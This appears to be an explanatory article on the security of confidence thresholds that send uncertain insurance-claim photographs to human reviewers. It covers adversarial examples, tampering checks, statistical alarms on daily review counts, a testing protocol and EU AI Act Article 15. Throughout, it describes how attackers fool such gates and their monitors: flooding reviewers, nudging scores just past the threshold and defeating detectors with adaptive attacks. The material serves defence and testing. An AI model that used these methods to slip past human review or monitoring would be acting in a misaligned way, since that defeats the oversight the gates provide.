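The EU AI Act requires human confirmation, regardless of the match's confidence, when AI systems identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

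Signs of tampering can trigger a review in the same way. The insurer could check whether a photograph has already appeared in another claim, or compare the model's decisions on the photograph and on a slightly distorted copy. OWASP describes the second method, which relies on the distortion disrupting an attacker's carefully computed changes more than the picture itself.

Simple checks may be more useful than the research on invisible pixel noise suggests. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. These figures cover only pages the detector was unsure about, so they don't show how many manipulated pages it classified confidently. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded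 more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including some with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

Honest customers also crop and blur photographs, for instance to hide a number plate, so a tampering check can raise false alarms. OWASP advises testing any detector of unusual inputs on normal traffic and setting it to keep false alarms tolerable. It also warns that such detectors often miss adversarial examples, because attackers design these to look ordinary. Visible patches are easier to find. NIST reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, so a claim that passes the tampering check may still be manipulated.

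### What shows up in the daily figures

The cheapest measure is to watch how many claims the gate withholds. If each of 10,000 claims independently has about a 10% chance of going to review, the daily number has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 30.$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the gate withholds at least about 90 more or 90 fewer claims than usual. The table shows what it would catch.

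| Event | Change in claims withheld per day | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes 500 claims look uncertain | 500 more | review queue |
| Attackers with 20 claims a day learn to pass the gate | 10 fewer | random audits |
| Attacker controls all photographs and reverses the ranking | none | random audits, reviewers' corrections |
| Model's owner makes 1% of customers look uncertain | up to 90 more | rejection rate for each group |
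| One customer tries many versions of a photograph | hardly any | that customer's earlier claims |

The alarm catches the flood on the first day but misses most other attacks. An attacker who forces only 80 extra reviews a day doesn't trigger it, yet uses up more than 40% of the reviewers' spare time. In practice the alarm would have to be less sensitive, because claims don't arrive independently and a hailstorm can fill the queue without any attack.

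The distribution of scores has the same weakness. The overconfidence attack on image classifiers raised average confidence to 0.996, which any operator would notice, but it altered every picture, whereas a fraudster alters only his own. If he stops as soon as his photographs clear the threshold, they may form a small cluster just above 0.95. Suppose an average of 200 honest claims a day score between 0.95 and 0.96, and the daily count has a standard deviation of about 14. An extra 18 claims would be hard to distinguish from normal variation on any one day, but over ten days the extra 180 would put the total about four standard deviations above the expected 2,000. An attacker who pushes the confidence as high as possible would avoid creating this cluster.

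Checking each customer's submissions separately is more useful against an attacker who is still searching for an input that passes the threshold. OWASP describes the typical pattern as a series of closely related inputs, often with rising confidence. It recommends comparing inputs over a longer period, because attackers can mix their attempts with unrelated requests. An honest customer who photographs the same dent five times may also look suspicious.

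### Security guidance and the EU AI Act

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, lists three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have withstood attacks so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a model's output mathematically. Confidence thresholds are not among them. All three defences have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy or heavy computation, and NIST cautions that new attacks may defeat defences that currently appear to work.

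Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats errors and attacks separately. Under the Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. A gate's good record on ordinary inputs is therefore evidence of resilience to errors, but only weak evidence of resilience to attacks.

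The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. That doesn't fit well when the model was already wrong and the attacker only raised its confidence, though the Act's broader wording on outputs and performance probably covers this case. An owner who distorts his own model's scores is not an unauthorised third party, so a regulator would presumably have to rely on other provisions.

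Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical standard for robustness and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, acknowledges that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. It also restates that a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

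Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The instructions for a high-risk system will then have to state the level of accuracy and robustness its provider tested.

### How to test a gate

A test should measure the gate as the operator will run it, against somebody who is trying to get past it:

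1. **Fix the threshold.** The tester chooses it on untampered cases with known answers, measures the false rejection rate on a separate sample, and leaves the threshold alone during the attacks. Adjusting it afterwards would measure a gate that nobody had in place when the attack came.
2. **Write down what the attacker can see and change.** The list should include simple methods such as cropping and blurring, and photographs of other people's cars, as well as computed pixel changes.
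3. **Attack every part of the system together.** If a verifier or a tampering check can also withhold a claim, the attack has to aim at it too.
4. **Try all three aims.** One attack should look for wrong answers with high confidence, another should raise the confidence of answers that are already wrong, and a third should lower the confidence of right ones to flood the reviewers. The tester keeps the worst result for each case and counts unsuccessful attempts in the total.
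5. **Report the false rejection rate and the missed manipulation rate at the same threshold, with the number of cases behind each.** If none of 20 manipulated claims gets through, the true rate for that attack could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Ignoring the third step can make a useless defence look effective. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, for example, tried randomized smoothing. On one set of questions, a smoothed probe on the LLaVA model had an AUROC of 0.784 against pictures made to attack the unsmoothed version, but only 0.200 when the attack took the smoothing into account. NIST calls for testing each defence with attacks designed specifically against it, and cites work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that defeated 13 published defences this way.

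The same study shows why one error rate isn't enough. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested their gate at three thresholds on sets of questions where the model was wrong half the time. The attack cut the accuracy of accepted answers from 81.4% to 47.7% at the strictest threshold, and from 62.6% to 51.3% at the loosest. But the loosest gate was already accepting 53% of the wrong answers before the attack, so its smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean it resisted the attack better.
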